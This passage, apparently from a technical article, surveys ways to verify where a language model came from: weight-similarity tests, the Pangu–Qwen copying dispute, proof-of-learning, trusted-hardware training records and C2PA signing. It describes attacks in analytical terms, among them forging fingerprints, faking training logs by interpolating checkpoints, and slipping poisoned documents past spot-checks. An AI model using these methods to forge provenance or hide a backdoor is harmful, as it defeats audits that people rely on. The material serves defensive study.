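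The tests can also examine parts of a model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines layers from Mistral 7B with others, and Zhu and colleagues could identify the parts the two models share. Zhang worked out that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24, which matches its developers' description.

Zhang's method starts with the *embeddings*, the list of *n* numbers by which a model represents each token. It finds the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's, and calculates a score *c* for how close that rotation is to a simple reordering. The maximum of *c* is *n*. For unrelated models, the p-value is approximately bounded by

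$$\ln p \le \ln(n!) - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

The first term accounts for the method picking the best of *n*! possible reorderings. In one experiment, Zhang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a different tokenizer, discarded its embeddings and trained it further. With an *n* of 896, *c* has to exceed about 102 before the bound drops below 1. Longer training made the old model easier to detect from the new embeddings. After 1.64 billion tokens, *c* was only 94.5, so the test found no evidence of copying. After 12 billion tokens, *c* was 325.9, and the p-value was 10^−20,806.

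Adding noise to the weights also failed to hide copying. Noise as large as the weights cut another small model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but lowered *c* only from 1,024 to 1,022. A more general rotation of the weights could defeat the embedding test, and Zhang acknowledges that a negative result at this stage does not rule out copying.

| What the second developer did | Result of the weight tests |
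|---|---|
| Trained the first model further | Related |
| Did the same, then reordered the units | Independent on the exact test, related on the robust one |
| Reused some of its layers in a new model | Related in those layers |
| Trained a new model on its answers | Independent |
| Trained on the same data from a new random start | Independent |
| Trained on different data from the same random start | Related |

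For the experiment in the last row, Zhang trained four small models, using two random starting points and two datasets. The method linked the models that shared a starting point. Two developers who used the same software, architecture and default seed could therefore appear related even if neither copied the other. A p-value of 10^−20,806 rules out only a coincidence between independent random starts, so a shared seed could still explain the match.

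### False accusations

As with backdoor detectors, false alarms can outnumber correct results when real copies are rare. If a website tests 10,000 unrelated models against one original, and the test has a false-positive rate of 1%, the site will falsely accuse about 100 of them. If the site also hosts 20 real copies and the test detects them all, about 100 of the 120 accusations are false. Comparing all 10,000 unrelated models with one another takes about 50 million tests and produces about 500,000 false accusations. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 5% when testing the 10,000 models against one original, the site would have to require a p-value below 5 in a million.

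The exact tests can easily meet that requirement. It is much harder to show that a method without a proof can meet it, because someone has to measure its errors on unrelated models. Finding no false positives in 141 unrelated pairs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.1%, or 210 false accusations per 10,000 unrelated pairs. That limit also assumes the pairs are independent, but they are all drawn from the same 21 models. Zhu and colleagues also ran the robust test on two models they had trained on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, it gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. A valid test occasionally gives a p-value that low for unrelated models, but anyone using the customary threshold of 0.05 would have called the last result evidence of copying.

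Some false claims may be deliberate. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, a fingerprint that depends on a model's weights and a choice of input tokens. The attacker repeatedly tries many inputs and keeps those that make two models' fingerprints more alike. This made the fingerprint of Qwen1.5-7B very similar to that of Llama 2 7B, an unrelated model, without changing either model. The attack resembles choosing a watermark key after seeing the response, and the remedy is similar. The parties must fix the inputs before the accuser sees the suspect model, or use a method that needs only the weights, like the one in *SELF*.

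A thief could also accuse the victim of copying. Zhang's test gives the same result whichever model comes first, so it can't show who copied whom. Settling that requires other evidence, such as a public log of when each developer signed its model.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, while Qwen2.5-14B uses all of them. Developers can turn a model like Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its weights and training further, which is called *upcycling*. Alibaba's licence permits others to build on this Qwen model if they give credit, so the accusation was mainly that Huawei had misrepresented the model's origin.

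The evidence was a simple fingerprint. For each layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four matrices in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. This gives four sequences per model, with one number for each layer. The correlations between Pangu's sequences and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The fingerprint also survived in a Qwen model that Alibaba is known to have upcycled from a smaller one.

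Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation within days. It said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation of 0.927 is less conclusive than it looks. A model with a few dozen layers gives only a few dozen numbers per sequence, and neighbouring layers often have similar values. Two sequences that both rise steadily have a correlation close to 1 whatever their origin. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values, but these test whether two sequences are unrelated, not whether two models started from independent weights. Independently trained models could have correlated sequences because similar training methods produce similar patterns across layers. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and the 12 models in the comparison are too few to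 show how often unrelated models reach 0.927.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the same fingerprint on a larger collection of models. The fingerprint correctly gave high scores to models with a shared base, but its scores for independently developed models overlapped considerably with those for models of different sizes from the same series. The paper's own fingerprint, which uses the square root of the sum of squared weights in each matrix, separated these groups better. If the weights average about zero and the matrices have the same shape in every layer, this measure differs from the standard deviation only by a constant factor, which does not affect a correlation. Much of the improvement may therefore come from including matrices outside the attention mechanism.

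The similarity between Pangu and Qwen justified an investigation, but not the accusers' further claims that Huawei had fabricated its technical report and that the main contributors probably knew. Zhang's later work still lists Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin. A weight test with a valid p-value would be stronger evidence of derivation than the correlations. Huawei could support its denial by publishing checkpoints from the start of training.

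### Replaying the training

Checkpoints can also support a claim about training data. Membership inference can suggest that a developer used a particular record, but not that the developer's list of training data is complete. In *proof-of-learning*, which researchers proposed in 2021, the developer saves regular checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training in each one and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The researchers hoped that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

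An honest developer's results rarely match the verifier's exactly, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors, and the order can vary between runs or between types of chip. The small differences grow over many training steps, so the verifier has to accept any result within some distance of the claimed checkpoint.

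A forger can use that tolerance to create a false training history. Suppose a thief has stolen a model whose weights are 100 units away from a set of random starting weights, and the verifier tolerates a difference of 0.1 units per interval. The thief saves 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints along a straight line from the random weights to the stolen ones, and claims to have used training data and settings that barely change the weights. When the verifier repeats the training for an interval, the weights stay almost where they were. That leaves them about 0.1 units from the next checkpoint, so the log passes.

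Researchers later demonstrated attacks of this kind, including some that construct training examples to fit a forged step. The original scheme concentrated its checks on the largest weight changes, so an attacker could also produce a few large changes by real training and forge the rest. A verifier can require realistic settings or limit the number of checkpoints. But with fewer checkpoints, rounding differences in honest training have longer to grow, so the verifier has to tolerate larger mismatches. Saving more checkpoints takes more storage, and 10,000 checkpoints of a 140-gigabyte model take up 1.4 petabytes.

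A newer approach tries to make training exactly reproducible, so that no tolerance is needed. Both sides calculate with more digits than they keep, so they usually round to the same number. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer records which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds it the same way. Every checkpoint should then match bit for bit. If the hashes of the final checkpoints differ, the two sides can compare hashes from halfway through training, then keep halving the disputed part until they find the first step on which they disagree. For 100,000 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons.

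To find every undeclared change, however, the verifier has to repeat the whole training run. Suppose a developer secretly adds one poisoned document to each of 250 training steps out of 100,000. A verifier who exactly repeats 100 randomly chosen steps has only a 22% chance of catching one. The chance may be lower if the verifier allows small differences in the weights, because a single document in a large batch may change them by less than the allowed amount.

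### Recording the training as it happens

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) rejects retraining a model as a way to check its origin, because retraining is expensive and rarely reproduces the same weights. It proposes recording each step of training on trusted hardware instead. The prototype uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip attests to the software on the machine and ties the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the resulting weights. An auditor who has the data can check that it matches the record.

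The prototype covered only fine-tuning on publicly available data in Microsoft's cloud, and nobody had tested how well it withstood attacks. Aguirre and Millet also wrote that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoor, although they admitted that it did not detect poisoned data. If the training data contain 250 poisoned documents, the record will include their hashes but won't identify them as poisoned. The record will still help an auditor who later learns which documents were poisoned.

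In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) extended this idea to a model's whole life, from data collection to deployment. Every step that changes a dataset or model must produce a signed record, and protected hardware keeps outsiders from interfering while the step runs. A verifier can then check whether somebody skipped a step, ran the steps in the wrong order or replaced a file between steps. They tested their prototype on fine-tuning two existing models, a much smaller job than training a large language model from scratch.

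Atlas counts cloud companies, model-sharing sites and developers as possible attackers, but it assumes that the hardware and the record-keeping service are trustworthy, and it excludes physical attacks. Spoczynski and colleagues recognised that developers may leave out some of the datasets or models they used. The hardware can attest to the inputs of every step it monitored, but if a developer passes off a copied model as a randomly initialised one, somebody has to check where that file came from.

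### Signed records for datasets

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of how photographs, videos and other files were made. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the standard to datasets and models. The publisher signs a dataset's hashes, as with a model release, and individual files can have their own signed records. A fine-tuned model's record lists the base model and the fine-tuning data as its *ingredients*, and a checkpoint's record lists the previous checkpoint and the data used since then. Tracing the ingredients back gives the model's declared lineage.

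Recorded hashes are useful when a dataset is a list of web addresses rather than a set of files. Suppose a developer downloads 10 million listed images a year after the list was published, and 3% no longer match their hashes. Most of the 300,000 changes may be harmless edits, but an attacker who bought an abandoned website could have made some of them. The developer can discard all the mismatched images without working out which changes were malicious.

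A developer could calculate exactly what share of records have a valid signature from an identified source. This *provenance coverage* would measure how well the data are documented, not how accurate they are. If a hospital signs 10,000 X-rays and its doctors misread 500 of them, coverage is 100% even though 5% of the labels are wrong. Similarly, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene, and an attacker can sign 250 poisoned documents and publish them under a real name.

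Signatures still help if the hospital later discovers that one doctor misread many X-rays, because it can then find the models whose records list that dataset. The search misses any model whose developer left the dataset off the list. Nothing in the record would reveal the omission, since C2PA's hashes only detect changes to declared ingredients.

### Degrees of descent

A p-value can provide evidence that a model started from another model's weights, but it doesn't measure how much the model inherited. Suppose two pairs of models both reach 40% of the maximum score on Zhang's test. If the embeddings have 896 numbers per token, the p-value is about 10^−25,600. If they have 4,096, it is about 10^−570,000. The second pair is no more closely related than the first, but the larger models provide more evidence. Zhang also acknowledges that the method can't yet work out family trees, such as which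 of two related models is closer to a third.

More direct measures of inheritance, such as the share of layers or training text, give different results. SOLAR-10.7B's developers took all of its initial layers from Mistral 7B, then trained it further. The text used to train Llama 2 makes up about 73% of Llemma's total training text. A distilled model may inherit no weights but still get much of its ability from another model's answers.

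Chen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with three reference points: independent origin, the same series and a shared base. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B belong to the same series, but by Zhu and colleagues' definition they would be independent if Alibaba trained each from its own random start. Both classifications can be correct because the first is based on a common developer and method, and the second on common weights. Anyone designing a lineage measure therefore has to specify the relationship before choosing a score or a threshold. A buyer worried about an inherited backdoor would ask whether weights were reused, while a developer whose terms forbid distillation would ask whether its model's answers were used to train another model.
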